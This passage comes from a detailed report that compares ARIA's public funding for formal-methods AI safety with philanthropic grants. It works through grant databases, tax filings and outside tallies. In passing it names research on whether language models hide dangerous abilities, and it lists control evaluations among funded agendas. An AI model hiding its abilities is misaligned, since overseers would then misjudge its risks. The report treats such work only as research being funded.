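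Giacobbe also has public funding. ARIA's *Mathematics for Safe AI* lists him, at the University of Birmingham, and Edoardo Manino, at the University of Manchester, as leaders of the seed project "Hardware-Level AI Safety Verification". ARIA signed Manchester's seed award in June 2025, five months before the Manifund grant. The two grants might pay for separate projects, or the Manifund grant might extend work that ARIA was already funding. Either way, adding them gives the correct total funding, but it would be wrong to count them as two independent teams.

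The estimate of ARIA's contracts put Manchester's seed award in the broad count because there was no description of it. The words "AI Safety Verification" in the ARIA title suggest that it belongs in the narrow count. Moving it there would raise ARIA's narrow total of £20.4 million by up to £500,000, the limit for a seed award.

### Close calls under the narrow count

Open Philanthropy's grant to Atlas Computing is the hardest to classify. Good Ventures' *Atlas Computing* describes the recipient as a non-profit "investigating the potential of formal specifications for steering future AI models", which is close to the definition of the narrow count. But the $100,000 was for exploring "various topics in technical AI safety" and for writing proposals that a funder might support later. All three counts exclude ARIA's original industrial pilots, which were also preparatory work. Including the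 Atlas grant would therefore favour the private side, so it is only a possible entry.

The grant is also easy to overlook or count twice. Open Philanthropy placed it under "Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building", which is separate from its work on the risks of advanced AI, so someone who searched only the AI grants would miss it. Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, pays for many of the grants that Open Philanthropy recommends, so a researcher who combined the two organisations' databases could count one payment twice.

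Open Philanthropy made a larger grant for Daniel Kang's research on zero-knowledge proofs in AI audits. Longterm Wiki's *University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign* lists it as $615,000 to the university over two years. A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement about secret data is true without revealing the data. For example, a company that won't hand over its model can publish a cryptographic fingerprint of it, run a test, and produce a proof that the score came from the model with that fingerprint. An outside auditor can then check the proof without seeing the model.

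This method uses mathematical proof for AI safety, but the theorem is about the audit and does not show that the model meets a specification. If the model fails its test badly, the company can produce an equally valid proof that it failed. The test also covers only a sample of inputs. The grant came from a call on the responsible governance of AI, which also suggests that Open Philanthropy saw the method as a tool for oversight. Leaving the grant out seems right, though including it would raise the narrow total from $128,000 to $743,000.

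The decision that affects the most money is whether to count grants for AI chip devices as formal-methods funding. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024) describes a separate $4.1 million round for devices that would enable "verification and automated compliance guarantees". The owner of a chip with such a device could show a foreign government that they were keeping to an agreement on AI, without exposing their data. "Verification" and "guarantees" here refer to enforcing agreements rather than to formal methods. Recipients include TamperSec ($461,000) and a "Security Layers Project" ($778,000).

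Some of these teams may use formal methods, since it makes sense to verify a security device. SFF again gives the purpose only as "General support", so its list doesn't show whether they do. The estimate of ARIA's contracts also left out an award that apparently pays for a report on the same mechanism, and including the idea only when private donors fund it would be inconsistent. Including the chip round and the zero-knowledge grant would bring the narrow total to $4.8 million, about 38 times the total without them.

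Topos raises a fairness problem in the other direction, because classifying money by its stated purpose works against donors who trust an organisation to choose its own projects. Most of ARIA's money for the two Topos bodies is in the narrow count because ARIA commissioned specific parts of a guarantee for AI systems. SFF's money for the Topos Institute is in the broad count because general support can pay for any of its mathematics. Yet the same researcher might do the same work under both grants. If all of SFF's support for Topos went into the narrow count, the total would rise to $561,000, which is more than four times the clear figure but still small.

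A similar doubt applies to the three theory groups in the table. The Agent Foundations Field Network, the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory and the Eisenstat Research Program study the mathematics of how an idealised, perfectly rational agent would learn, decide and change. Such theory might later support a guarantee, as the broad count requires, but SFF doesn't describe what the groups will produce. Their five grants could therefore add anywhere from nothing to $1.08 million to that count. The Eisenstat programme accounts for $696,000 of this. Its name differs slightly between the two years, so it could appear as two groups in a list sorted by recipient.

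### Open Philanthropy's call for safety research

In early 2025, Open Philanthropy invited proposals for technical AI safety research and expected to spend about $40 million over five months, which is more than the broad total. Its *Request for Proposals* lists 21 research areas, none of which names formal verification or theorem proving.

Most of the areas concern experiments on language models, such as searching for inputs that make a model misbehave, testing whether it hides dangerous abilities, or reading its intentions from its internal activity. The word "specification" appears in the description of exercises in which one team tries to make an AI system follow a set of safety rules and another looks for exceptions. These exercises test whether the system follows the rules but do not prove that it does.

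The nearest match is two areas under the heading "Trust from first principles". Open Philanthropy compares its aim there to the trust people place in nuclear power stations and rockets because tested theories explain how they work. In one of the two areas, which is among its favourites, Open Philanthropy asks for ways to use knowledge of a model's internal structure to estimate how often the model will do something very rare and very bad.

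Testing is of little use for estimating the risk of very rare failures. If a model misbehaves on one input in a billion, a test of a million random inputs has about a 0.1 per cent chance of finding a failure. If people then send the model a billion messages a day, it will misbehave about once a day. An estimate calculated from the network itself could reveal the risk without anyone finding an input that triggers the failure.

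Dalrymple and colleagues count some probability estimates as verification, so a project in this area could be included in the narrow count if it met their conditions. A method that only predicts rare outputs better than sampling does would not qualify. The call requires only efficient estimates, so grants made under it can't be classified by area alone.

The group's other area is theory about why models generalise well or badly. Some of that work could enter the broad count, depending on what each project delivers.

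Open Philanthropy says its list of areas is "biased toward areas that our grant evaluators have familiarity with" and that its priorities will probably change, so the list is not a verdict against formal methods. It also expected to fund some research outside the list. But it gave priority to applications within the list and set a high bar for entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligent systems, a category that might otherwise have suited an ambitious verification project. A formal-methods team could apply, but it was less likely to be funded than a team that studied model behaviour.

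### The AI for Math Fund as a test of the broad count

The AI for Math Fund makes up about half of the broad total. Its first round awarded $18 million to 29 projects, an average of about $620,000. Renaissance Philanthropy lists the project titles without individual grant amounts, so the list doesn't show how much went to any one type of project.

Renaissance Philanthropy (2025) later announced a further $13.5 million from the fund and XTX, bringing the fund's commitments to $31.5 million. The announcement is dated 5 March 2025, but the year must be 2026, because it describes the 2025 winners and invites applications by 30 March 2026. Of the new money, $10.5 million is for a second round of grants and $3 million is for very small grants and other support for the field. According to Renaissance Philanthropy's *AI for Math Fund*, second-round grants will range from $100,000 to $1 million, with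 decisions due in August 2026. The totals here include only first-round awards and exclude the $13.5 million, which is treated as a budget.

XTX and Gerko have also given outside the fund. Renaissance Philanthropy's *Lean FRO and Mathlib receive $10M from XTX Markets Founder Alex Gerko* describes two gifts of $5 million, one to Lean FRO, which develops the Lean language, and one to Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics written in Lean. In October 2026, XTX gave £5 million for a laboratory at Imperial College London led by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard. According to Imperial's *£5 million grant to establish new laboratory for AI-assisted mathematics at Imperial* (2026), the laboratory will work on the Langlands program, a search for connections between distant parts of mathematics, and will check its results in Lean.

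| What the broad total includes | Dollars | Pounds |
|---|---|---|
| All clear entries | $35.4 million | £25.9 million |
| All except the Imperial laboratory | $28.6 million | £20.9 million |
| All except the AI for Math Fund | $17.4 million | £12.7 million |
| No money from XTX, Gerko or the fund | $0.6 million | £0.4 million |
| All clear entries, with the fund's commitments in place of its awards | $48.9 million | £35.8 million |

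The broad philanthropic total falls by half if the fund alone is left out, and to about $561,000 (the Giacobbe grant and the two Topos grants) if everything connected with XTX is left out. The total therefore depends almost entirely on whether the XTX-connected gifts to mathematics count as AI safety.

The best argument for counting these gifts is that verified software needs the tools they pay for. Better Lean software should make long proofs, like the one for AI Engineer's compression program, easier to write and read. Gerko's gift to Mathlib will also pay for "definitions useful for programming", which help someone verifying code more directly than a new theorem in number theory would. In Imperial College London's *Generous donation to advance AI for mathematics*, Tom Kalil, Renaissance Philanthropy's chief executive, says that combining AI and mathematics could "strengthen hardware and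 software security".

The fund looks for projects that no university or company laboratory has a reason to do alone, such as open data and shared tools. If it chooses well, its grants pay for work that otherwise wouldn't be done, which also partly answers the objection that AI companies would build provers without donors' help.

However, the fund's stated aim is to advance mathematics. Security is a side benefit, and the grants would be just as worthwhile to a donor who thought AI posed no danger. Some of them could also make AI more capable. For example, the University of Cambridge describes a project on models that can represent and manipulate the state of a proof.

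The fund also makes the comparison with ARIA lopsided. The public side consists of one programme, while the broad count on the private side includes any donor who supports automated mathematics. Governments also fund research on proof assistants and category theory through bodies other than ARIA. A fair broad comparison would have to add those grants, and would then measure support for formal mathematics in general. The total without XTX's money is more informative about who pays for formal-methods AI safety, even though the broad count, as defined, includes that money.

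A few of the fund's projects nearly qualify for the middle count. "Large Language Models for Lattice-Theoretic Reasoning of Reactive Programs" concerns programs that run continuously and respond to events, such as a lift controller. "GNN-SMT" appears to concern SMT solvers, the automatic reasoning tools that verifiers such as Dafny rely on. If both projects were average-sized and had safety or security as their stated reason, they would add about $1.2 million to the middle total, raising it more than tenfold. Neither title contains such a reason, so both projects stay in the broad count.

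### When several funders pay

Funders sometimes pool their money in one funding call, which can make it impossible to tell who paid for which project. For example, a government might put in £6 million and private donors £4 million to fund ten projects at £1 million each, two of them in formal methods. If every project gets 60% of its money from the government and 40% from the donors, the donors paid £800,000 of the £2 million spent on formal methods. If the donors chose their own projects, they may have paid all of it or none.

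Dividing each project's grant by the funders' overall shares can give badly wrong figures, as it does for the chip round. Tallinn contributed $2.7 million to that round, the Future of Life Institute $1 million and a third donor, Blake Borgeson, $400,000. The institute therefore supplied about 24 per cent of the money. Applying that share to the largest grant, $1,229,000 for the engineering firm Amodo Design, would credit the institute with about $300,000, but the institute gave Amodo nothing. Tallinn paid $1,094,000 and Borgeson paid the rest.

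SFF published how much each donor gave to each recipient, so readers can divide that round exactly by donor. All three donors are private, so the division affects only how much is credited to each. Separating the public and private money in a jointly funded call requires the same detail. The totals leave out the Alignment Project, which the UK AI Security Institute runs with outside funders. Assigning the whole call to the government would hide the private contributions, and assigning a fixed share to donors would assume that they paid for formal work in proportion to their share of the whole call.

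An organisation can also receive both public and private money. The Topos Institute's *Supporters* page lists ARIA, DARPA, SFF, Tallinn and Atlas Computing. If ARIA pays for a project and Tallinn pays the rent, the project depends on both, although only ARIA's contract describes it. Atlas may also have passed on money from other donors, and adding Atlas's income to Topos's would count that money twice.

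SFF's 2024 list includes more intermediaries of this kind, which help direct money to other organisations. SFF recommended $530,000 for the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, $522,000 for Longview Philanthropy and $90,000 for Manifund. The totals exclude all of this money, so the Giacobbe grant cannot be counted twice.

ARIA's programme and SFF also both fund Metaculus, Timaeus, the Meaning Alignment Institute, the AI & Democracy Foundation and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. SFF recommended about $2.6 million for these five in its 2024 and 2025 rounds, six times what it recommended for Topos. Most of their work is forecasting, governance or research on how models learn, and none of it is included in the counts. On these lists, Tallinn's money and ARIA's overlap more in the social and experimental research around Safeguarded AI than in work on proofs.

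### Grants missing from the lists

Some funders let recipients stay out of public reports. The Long-Term Future Fund collects donations and makes small grants, many of them to individuals. Of its 327 grantees between January 2022 and April 2023, 52 asked the fund not to publish reports on their grants (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, *April 2023*, 2023). Those grants were worth $1.41 million, about an eighth of the $12.16 million that the fund paid out. They averaged only $27,000, but five grants of that size for formal work would double the total narrow money that can be identified.

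The same report covers 16 months of grants, so a grant from early 2022 could have gone unreported for more than a year. SFF's combined list of past recommendations has a similar delay. Longterm Wiki's *Survival and Flourishing Fund Recommendations* reproduces the list with a warning that recent recommendations "might not be listed yet". SFF says that its separate announcements contain most of its final recommendations and that it may add others later, so Atlas Computing's absence from the 2024 and 2025 announcements doesn't prove that Tallinn gave it nothing.

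Other lists are deliberately selective. Future of Life Institute's *2025 Grants* includes only "some of the institutional grants" from that year, and the institute lists the winners of its research calls on other pages. SFF's announcement includes the institute's $1 million for the chip round, so anyone combining both organisations' pages would need to check for duplicates.

Large new grants could soon make the narrow total out of date. In 2026, Schmidt Sciences, the philanthropy of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, ran a call for research on understanding, predicting and controlling the risks of advanced AI. *Request for Proposal, Science of Trustworthy AI (2026)* lists two sizes of award, up to $1 million and from $1 million to more than $5 million. Proofs about AI systems could fit the call, and a single $1 million award for them would raise the narrow total almost ninefold.

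Vague descriptions are a bigger problem than late publication, because a delayed grant eventually appears. SFF promptly published the sum, donor and receiving charity for both of its Topos grants, but the description "General support" doesn't show whether the money paid for world models or unrelated mathematics. One more sentence about each grant would settle most of these cases. SFF is more open than ARIA about fiscal sponsors, because it names the projects behind them. Its 2025 list shows Ashgro receiving money for the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory, the Agent Foundations Field Network and several other projects.

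## Tax filings and recipients' statements: donations missing from the lists

The Beneficial AI Foundation, a small American non-profit that works on AI-written verified code, took in $1.99 million in 2023 and 2024. None of the grants counted so far went to it, although its income was more than 15 times the size of the only philanthropic grant that clearly fits the narrow count. Tax returns and recipients' websites can reveal such funding, but they usually omit either the donor or the amount.

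### What the law makes public

In the United States, a private foundation must list its grants in its yearly tax return and name its own large donors. A public charity that gives an American organisation more than $5,000 must list that grant too, but it can withhold the names of the people who give to it. A family's support for a research group is therefore on public record if it comes through the family's foundation, but if the family writes a personal cheque, the group's return shows at most an anonymous sum.

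A donor-advised fund can hide the donor even when the grant is listed. Kindora's *Future of Life Institute*, a summary of the institute's returns, lists two payments to the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which runs many such funds. It names the projects that one payment, of $2.5 million, was for. The other, of $10 million, was for "charitable work in support of FLI's mission". Outsiders can't trace the second payment further because the community foundation does not publish which account paid for which grant.

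Small organisations disclose even less. According to ProPublica's *Topos Institute*, part of its database of American tax returns, a non-profit with under $200,000 of revenue and under $500,000 of assets can file a shorter form, and one with under $50,000 of revenue need only confirm that it still exists. British charities publish their total income in their accounts but name few donors. A British group's ARIA funding is therefore easier to find than its private donations, because ARIA itself names recipients.

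Tax returns also arrive late. The Topos Institute is an American category theory group that ARIA also funds. Its accountant signed the return for the year to September 2024 in July 2025, more than nine months after that year ended.

### One return, line by line

That return, Topos Institute's *FY24 Form 990*, divides the group's contributions in two:

| Source | Year to September 2024 |
|---|---|
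| Government grants | $980,445 |
| All other contributions | $795,474 |
| Total | $1,775,919 |

On the same form, a charity with broad public support lists each contributor who gave at least $5,000 or 2 per cent of the year's contributions, whichever is greater. For Topos, the threshold was $35,518. The public copy lists nine sums, from $38,128 to $619,317, without names. They total $1,672,215, which leaves $103,704 from contributors below the threshold.

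The sums alone don't show who gave what. The two largest add up to $978,620, less than $2,000 short of the government total, so perhaps two agencies gave them and the largest private gift was $170,000. But the first, fourth, fifth and sixth sums add up to $979,784, which is even closer, and in that case the largest private gift was $359,303. Both readings could be wrong.

The grant lists don't help much either. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) recommended $213,000 for Topos in 2024, of which $120,000 was an advance. None of the nine sums on the form matches that total, the advance or the remaining $93,000. The money may have arrived after September, or the form may combine it with another gift from the same donor.

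Topos Institute's website names donors but gives no amounts or dates, so a donor listed there may have given nothing in the year of the return. It lists six major donors: Jaan Tallinn, Jed McCaleb, Margaret Morgan and Wesley Phoa (as a couple), the quantum computing company Quantinuum, the Stanhill Foundation and Blake Borgeson. Phoa and Borgeson also sit on the institute's board. The website separately lists ten grant-makers, including the US Air Force's research office and Chevron.

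A less obvious part of the return gives a minimum for large private gifts. To show that it has broad public support, a charity must add up what each private donor gave over five years and report the excess over 2 per cent of its total support. For Topos, the 2 per cent line was $123,349 and the combined excess was $1,563,604. At least one donor must have crossed the line, so large private donors gave at least

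$1,563,604 + $123,349 = $1,686,953

between 2019 and 2024, out of total contributions of $6.1 million. If six donors crossed it, they gave $2.3 million. The calculation leaves out governments and publicly supported charities, so a rich donor who used a donor-advised fund would not appear in it.

The return shows little about what donors wanted. Topos spent $1.1 million on research, which it describes as collaborative modelling, collective intelligence and research ethics, and smaller amounts on workshops and on teaching materials such as a free textbook. At the end of the year, donors had restricted only $30,954 of its $954,745 in net assets. Topos could use most of the money it held for any of its work, which supports keeping private gifts to Topos in the broad count.

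The return also shows government funding from outside ARIA, which a comparison of ARIA with philanthropy leaves out. More than half of the year's contributions came from governments, and ARIA could have supplied little of that because it signed its first award to the institute in the last three months of the year. Topos Institute's *FY24 Single Audit Reports* (2025) suggests that US federal agencies supplied most of the $980,445, since non-profits must have this type of audit if they spend at least $750,000 of federal grant money in a year.

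Two changes make later years harder to interpret. Topos Institute's *FY25 Financial Statements* (2026) combines the institute's finances with those of a subsidiary. Topos Research UK has large ARIA grants of its own, but it is a legally independent organisation according to Topos Institute's *Legal information*, so the American return described here does not cover its income.

### The Beneficial AI Foundation

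The president of the Beneficial AI Foundation is the physicist Max Tegmark, another author of the 2024 paper on guaranteed safe AI. In a job advertisement, the foundation describes its aim as "turbocharging formal verification with AI tools". It wants to replace neural networks that nobody can check with verified code that does what they have learned to do. This work belongs in the narrow count because its purpose is AI safety and its proofs would cover the AI system itself. Any ordinary software that the foundation verifies along the way would belong in the middle count.

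| Year | Revenue | Expenses | Assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $0 | $821 | $0 |
| 2023 | $1,865,000 | $644,009 | $1,230,297 |
| 2024 | $125,000 | $670,550 | $720,808 |

The first row comes from Cause IQ's *Beneficial Ai Foundation* and the other two from Grantable's *Beneficial Ai Foundation*. Both sites summarise tax returns.

Despite its name, the foundation is almost certainly a public charity, which can keep its donors' names private. Civic Intelligence's *MAX TEGMARK* lists its 2023 and 2024 returns as ordinary Form 990s, which public charities file. Grantable labels the returns as Form 990-PF, the form for private foundations, whose large donors' names are public. But Grantable has no entries for the figures that only a private foundation must calculate, such as its minimum payout.

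Tegmark is president of both the Future of Life Institute and the foundation, so the money may have come from the institute. Kindora lists no grant from the institute to the foundation, but this is only weak evidence against that explanation, since the institute could have given through an intermediary and Kindora's records contain errors. For example, Kindora dates the institute's $162.6 million gift to establish the Lightcone Foundation to 2025, although Civic Intelligence lists a Lightcone return for 2022.

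The Beneficial AI Foundation gave more than half of what it spent to other organisations. Impala, a fundraising database, lists $440,300 to the University of California, Berkeley, and $314,200 to Good Ventures, the much larger foundation behind many of Open Philanthropy's grants. It is odd for a foundation to pay a much larger one, but the Future of Life Institute also paid Good Ventures, for a fellowship programme for machine-learning researchers. The Beneficial AI Foundation may have been contributing to the same programme, in which case the $314,200 did not pay for formal methods.

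Subtracting the grants from two years of expenses gives the cost of the foundation's own work:

$1,314,559 − $754,500 = $560,059.

This figure is a better measure of its verification research than its income is. It includes the organisation's running costs, as ARIA's awards to companies and universities usually do.

### LawZero

The amount that each of LawZero's named donors gave is not public. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who also worked on the 2024 paper, launched the non-profit in Montreal in June 2025 with about $30 million. LawZero announced this as a single total for all its backers, and those named at the launch included Tallinn, Open Philanthropy, the Future of Life Institute, Schmidt Sciences and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation.

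Nothing suggests that the five backers split the $30 million equally, at $6 million each. The community foundation may also have passed on money from someone else's account. Anyone working out the split from the donors' records would have to check whether the foundation's donation to LawZero came from another backer's grant.

How LawZero's work is classified matters more than how the funding is split. LawZero is developing Scientist AI, a system meant to explain and predict events without pursuing goals of its own. One planned use is to estimate the probability that another AI's proposed action would cause harm and block the action if that probability is too high.

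The argument for including LawZero's guardrail in the narrow count is that Dalrymple and colleagues accept a verifier whose estimate converges on the right answer with more computation, and Bengio's theoretical work aims at such estimates. But a theorem about an ideal estimator does not limit the errors of the neural network used in its place. Unless LawZero can prove a limit on those errors, its guardrail belongs with the other probabilistic guardrails, outside all three counts. The theory could qualify on its own, in the narrow or the broad count, depending on how close it comes to a usable guarantee.

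No published budget separates the two, so LawZero is a possible entry that could be worth anything from nothing to $30 million. The upper figure is more than 230 times the clear narrow total of $128,000, so including it would make LawZero almost the entire private total. The range at the end of this section leaves LawZero out, partly for that reason and partly because its main backers are known.

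### Atlas Computing and ALTER

Atlas Computing has received at least $100,000 from Open Philanthropy and £60,000 (about $82,000) from ARIA, and neither payment was clearly for proofs. Topos lists Atlas among its grant-makers, so some of Atlas's income has gone on to other groups. Atlas's total income can't be estimated from the Open Philanthropy and ARIA payments, and without that total, the amount it received from other sources can't be calculated.

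Funding for the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience (ALTER) is harder to trace because its ARIA money probably goes through Ashgro, the fiscal sponsor. SFF has also paid Ashgro for the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory, which works on a subject close to that of Vanessa Kosoy, the leader of ALTER's ARIA theory project. Public and private money may therefore be supporting the same research.

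A sponsor reports the income of all its projects as one total on its tax return, so even the complete return would not show ALTER's share. The sponsor or the project would have to publish that figure separately.

### Organisations paid by both sides

ARIA's payment lists for the first half of 2026 include several organisations that also receive or manage philanthropic money. The amounts cover only payments above £25,000.

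| Organisation | Paid by ARIA | Philanthropic money |
|---|---|---|
| Topos Institute | £75,795 (April–June) | $795,474 in the year to September 2024 |
| Timaeus | £84,559 (May) | Part of about $2.6 million that SFF recommended for five groups |
| Atlas Computing | £60,000 (June) | $100,000 from Open Philanthropy |
| Ashgro | £374,091 (January–June) | SFF grants for several sponsored projects |
| Amodo Design | £1,589,848 (January–June) | $1,229,000 from SFF's chip round |
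| Renaissance Philanthropy | £2,177,829 to its UK arm (January–June) | Manages the AI for Math Fund |

Topos is the only organisation in the table with sizeable funding from both ARIA and philanthropic funders that is clearly relevant to formal methods. Timaeus studies how models learn, and Amodo's philanthropic money was for chip devices. ARIA's payments to Ashgro cover at least one theory project, but ARIA does not label the payments by project.

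Renaissance Philanthropy could cause the most confusion. It distributes money from XTX Markets and other donors, so a researcher might reasonably count all its grants as philanthropy. But its British arm also received six payments of public money from ARIA in six months. ARIA does not name the programme behind them. None of the labelled Safeguarded AI awards went to Renaissance, so the money is probably for another field. If the British arm passes some of it on as grants, a total of private giving would have to exclude them. A total that included both those grants and ARIA's payments to Renaissance would count the same money twice.

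ARIA may also become a much larger source of income for Topos than it was in the 2024 return. At the rate of its listed payments in one quarter of 2026, ARIA would pay the American institute about $410,000 a year, roughly half of what private donors gave in the year to September 2024. If Topos's total income rises in later returns, the increase may therefore be public money. Anyone using the total to measure philanthropy also needs to check the line for government grants.

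### A range for the missing donations

The Beneficial AI Foundation and Topos have published enough information to estimate how much private money the earlier totals left out. A donation counts as missing here if it is absent from those totals, even if another page names the donor.

The minimum for the foundation is the $560,059 that it spent on its own work, assuming that this work was the verification research it advertises. For Topos, it is the year's private contributions minus the whole SFF grant for 2024, in case all of that grant arrived during the year:

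$795,474 − $213,000 = $582,474.

The maximum is the foundation's entire income plus all of Topos's private contributions. Every count includes the foundation's money, but only the broad one includes Topos's.

| Count | Minimum | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow and middle | $0.56 million (£0.41 million) | $1.99 million (£1.46 million) |
| Broad | $1.14 million (£0.84 million) | $2.79 million (£2.05 million) |

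Adding the undisclosed donations would raise the narrow total from $0.13 million to between $0.69 million and $2.12 million, five to 17 times its previous size. The broad total would rise by only 3 to 8 per cent, because it consists mostly of gifts for mathematics.

The maximum is certainly too high for the narrow count. About $675,000 of the foundation's income was still unspent at the end of 2024, and the $314,200 paid to Good Ventures was probably for something other than formal methods. Even if Berkeley used its whole grant for verification, the foundation's spending on formal methods by then was about $1.0 million, half of the maximum. For Topos, some of the unnamed gifts may be grants on older SFF lists, and others may have paid for the textbook or the research on ethics.

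The foundation received $1,865,000 of its money in 2023, before Safeguarded AI opened its first call. A comparison of new donations since then would include at most the $125,000 it received in 2024, but a comparison of spending would also include the 2023 gifts to the extent that the foundation used them later.

The range could also be too low for the whole field because it covers only two organisations. It leaves out funding for Atlas, ALTER, Timaeus and Topos Research UK, and for researchers whose donors pay a university directly.

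## Outside analysts' estimates of how AI safety money is divided

The main outside tallies of AI safety funding don't compare ARIA directly with philanthropic grants for verification. Stephen McAleese's *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, updated in January 2025, divides the money by funder but has no line for ARIA. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* divides it by research agenda, but its entry for guaranteed safe AI combines public and private money in one figure.

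### McAleese's total by funder

McAleese went through the grant databases of Open Philanthropy and other funds and picked out grants for reducing risks from advanced AI, especially risks to humanity's survival. Work on privacy, fairness and disinformation doesn't count. McAleese gives these figures for 2024:

| Funder or fund | 2024 |
|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | $63.6 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | $13.2 million |
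| National Science Foundation (NSF), an American government agency | $10 million |
| OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants | $9.9 million |
| Future of Life Institute | $5 million |
| Long-Term Future Fund | $4 million |
| AI Safety Fund, set up by AI companies | $3 million |
| Manifund | $1.5 million |
| Other | $1 million |
| Total | $111.2 million |

The five philanthropic funders account for $87.3 million, nearly four fifths of the total. About half of the Long-Term Future Fund's money comes from Open Philanthropy, so McAleese left those transfers out of Open Philanthropy's figures to avoid double counting.

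Most of these sums are closer to the amounts awarded than to the amounts spent. Open Philanthropy's totals vary a lot from year to year because it often makes large grants that last several years, such as the $11 million over five years it awarded to CHAI, a research centre, in 2021. If CHAI spent that money evenly, $2.2 million of it paid for work in 2024, but none of it appears in the 2024 total. The Future of Life Institute's $5 million is an estimate based on the grant programmes it announced.

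The NSF planned to spend $20 million on AI safety research over 2023 and 2024, of which $5 million came from Open Philanthropy. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* says that this programme granted $18 million in 2024 and names only Open Philanthropy as the funder. An analyst who relied on that entry would credit a private donor with money that came mostly from the American government. The review lists the programme as related to guaranteed safe AI, so some of the money may have paid for formal methods.

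McAleese also collects older estimates of $9 million for 2017, about $40 million for 2019 and between $10 million and $50 million for 2020. All of them predate ARIA's programme, so they are useful only as history.

### Adding ARIA to McAleese's table

McAleese's table in effect counts ARIA's contribution as zero. A correction could use any of at least four figures, each published by ARIA or derived from its records. The table below converts them at $1.36 to the pound. At the rate McAleese uses, about $1.27, each figure would be about 7 per cent lower.

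| ARIA figure added | Amount | New total | ARIA's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $111.2 million | 0% |
| Whole budget (£59 million) | $80.2 million | $191.4 million | 42% |
| A quarter of the four-year budget (£14.75 million) | $20.1 million | $131.3 million | 15% |
| Awards signed in 2024 (£6.4 million) | $8.7 million | $119.9 million | 7% |
| Expenditure in 2024–25 (£2.3 million) | $3.2 million | $114.4 million | 3% |

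ARIA is either the largest funder in the table, ahead of Open Philanthropy, or one of the smaller ones, depending on whether the table counts its whole budget, its recorded expenditure or its awards. The whole budget is plainly wrong for a one-year table. Recorded expenditure is the best evidence of how much work ARIA paid for, and it can't understate calendar year 2024, because ARIA recorded no research spending before April 2024 and the figure runs to March 2025. But the other lines count a multi-year grant in full when the donor makes it, so expenditure is a poor match for them and the awards are the fairest figure to add.

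Dividing the budget by four gives more than six times the amount ARIA recorded for 2024–25, but almost exactly the £14.6 million it recorded for 2025–26.

A reader who posted an earlier table under McAleese's overview had the same difficulty with another British programme. The government had announced £100 million for a taskforce on advanced AI models. The reader entered $20 million for 2024, noting that it was unclear how many years the £100 million covered. The reader also estimated the Future of Life Institute's spending at $30 million, assuming it could get $300 million from a cryptocurrency donation and spend it over ten years. McAleese's later figure for the institute was $5 million. The reader's total was $189 million, 70 per cent above McAleese's, partly because it also included $30 million of spending by AI companies.

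Announcements can also mislead after plans change. ARIA's archived page on its machine-learning organisation has a cancellation notice at the top, but further down it still says "we will award £18m to a non-profit entity". A search for announced sums would find that sentence.

Even with the right ARIA figure, the 7 per cent in the reworked table is ARIA's share of all AI safety funding. Open Philanthropy's $63.6 million pays for many kinds of research, and McAleese does not divide it by subject. ARIA's share of formal-methods funding must be much higher if funders' lists of philanthropic grants are nearly complete.

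### The estimate for guaranteed safe AI

The Shallow review divides the field by subject. In 2024, its compilers spent about an hour on each agenda and used only public information. They hoped to show funders what had already received money, but admitted that "this proves to be hard".

The analysts put announced funding for guaranteed safe AI at more than $10 million for 2023 and 2024 combined, and its staff at 10 to 50 full-time equivalents (two people working half-time count as one). They list the funders as the UK government, Open Philanthropy, SFF and "Mila / CIFAR", two Canadian research institutes, but do not say how much each gave.

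It is unclear whether the figure of "more than $10 million" includes ARIA's budget, its awards or something else. The whole budget would be about $80 million, and a reviewer who meant to include it would probably have written a larger number. ARIA's awards up to the end of 2024 fit better. If the total were exactly $10 million and included those awards, the other funders would have given $1.3 million between them. Using ARIA's recorded expenditure instead would raise their apparent contribution to $6.8 million, even though they had given no more. Because "more than $10 million" is only a minimum, subtracting ARIA's money from it can't give a total for philanthropy.

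Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic research has a separate entry, with ARIA listed among its funders. According to a footnote, ARIA supports this research only indirectly, by paying Kosoy for work on guaranteed safe AI. Someone adding up funding across agendas could therefore count her ARIA grant twice or not at all.

Another nearby entry covers the theory team at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an American non-profit. The review describes the team's work as "mech interp plus formal verification", where "mech interp" means working out what a network computes from its internal parts. The team had $1.7 million of announced funding from the Future of Life Institute and SFF, more than 13 times the clear narrow total in funders' lists. The mention of verification is not enough to put the work in the narrow count. According to the review's 2025 edition, a project of the consultancy Arb Research,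 the agenda currently aims to predict a network's behaviour at least as accurately as sampling does. Such predictions could support a guarantee later, so the agenda might belong in the broad count.

### Money and staff compared

The 2024 review gives both funding and staff numbers for some agendas and organisations, so readers can check one against the other. The last column shows announced funding per staff member per year, averaged over two years.

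| Agenda or organisation | Staff | Announced funding, 2023–24 | Funding per person per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed safe AI | 10–50 | Over $10 million | At least $100,000 to $500,000 |
| Control evaluations | 9 | $6.4 million | $355,000 |
| FAR AI, a safety research group | 25 | $10.3 million | $205,000 |
| ARC's theory team | 1–10 | $1.7 million | $85,000 to $850,000 |
| Learning-theoretic agenda | 3 | $123,000 | $20,500 |

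These figures are rough because funders may have announced money in 2023 or 2024 that recipients will spend later. But $20,500 per person a year would not pay for a full-time researcher in most rich countries. Either some of the three people work for very little, or the $123,000 leaves out some funding, most obviously Kosoy's ARIA grant.

ARIA's contracts provide a similar check on the staff estimate for guaranteed safe AI. McAleese's rule of thumb is that an employee costs an organisation about twice their gross salary. Suppose a theory researcher in Britain earns £50,000 and so costs £100,000 a year. ARIA's 2024 theory awards, worth £5.5 million and almost all for one year, would then pay for about 55 people. That exceeds the review's upper limit of 50, even without counting people paid by donors, universities or other governments. The number could be lower if the teams spent more on equipment,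 travel or senior staff, but the bottom of the range looks much too low for the end of 2024.

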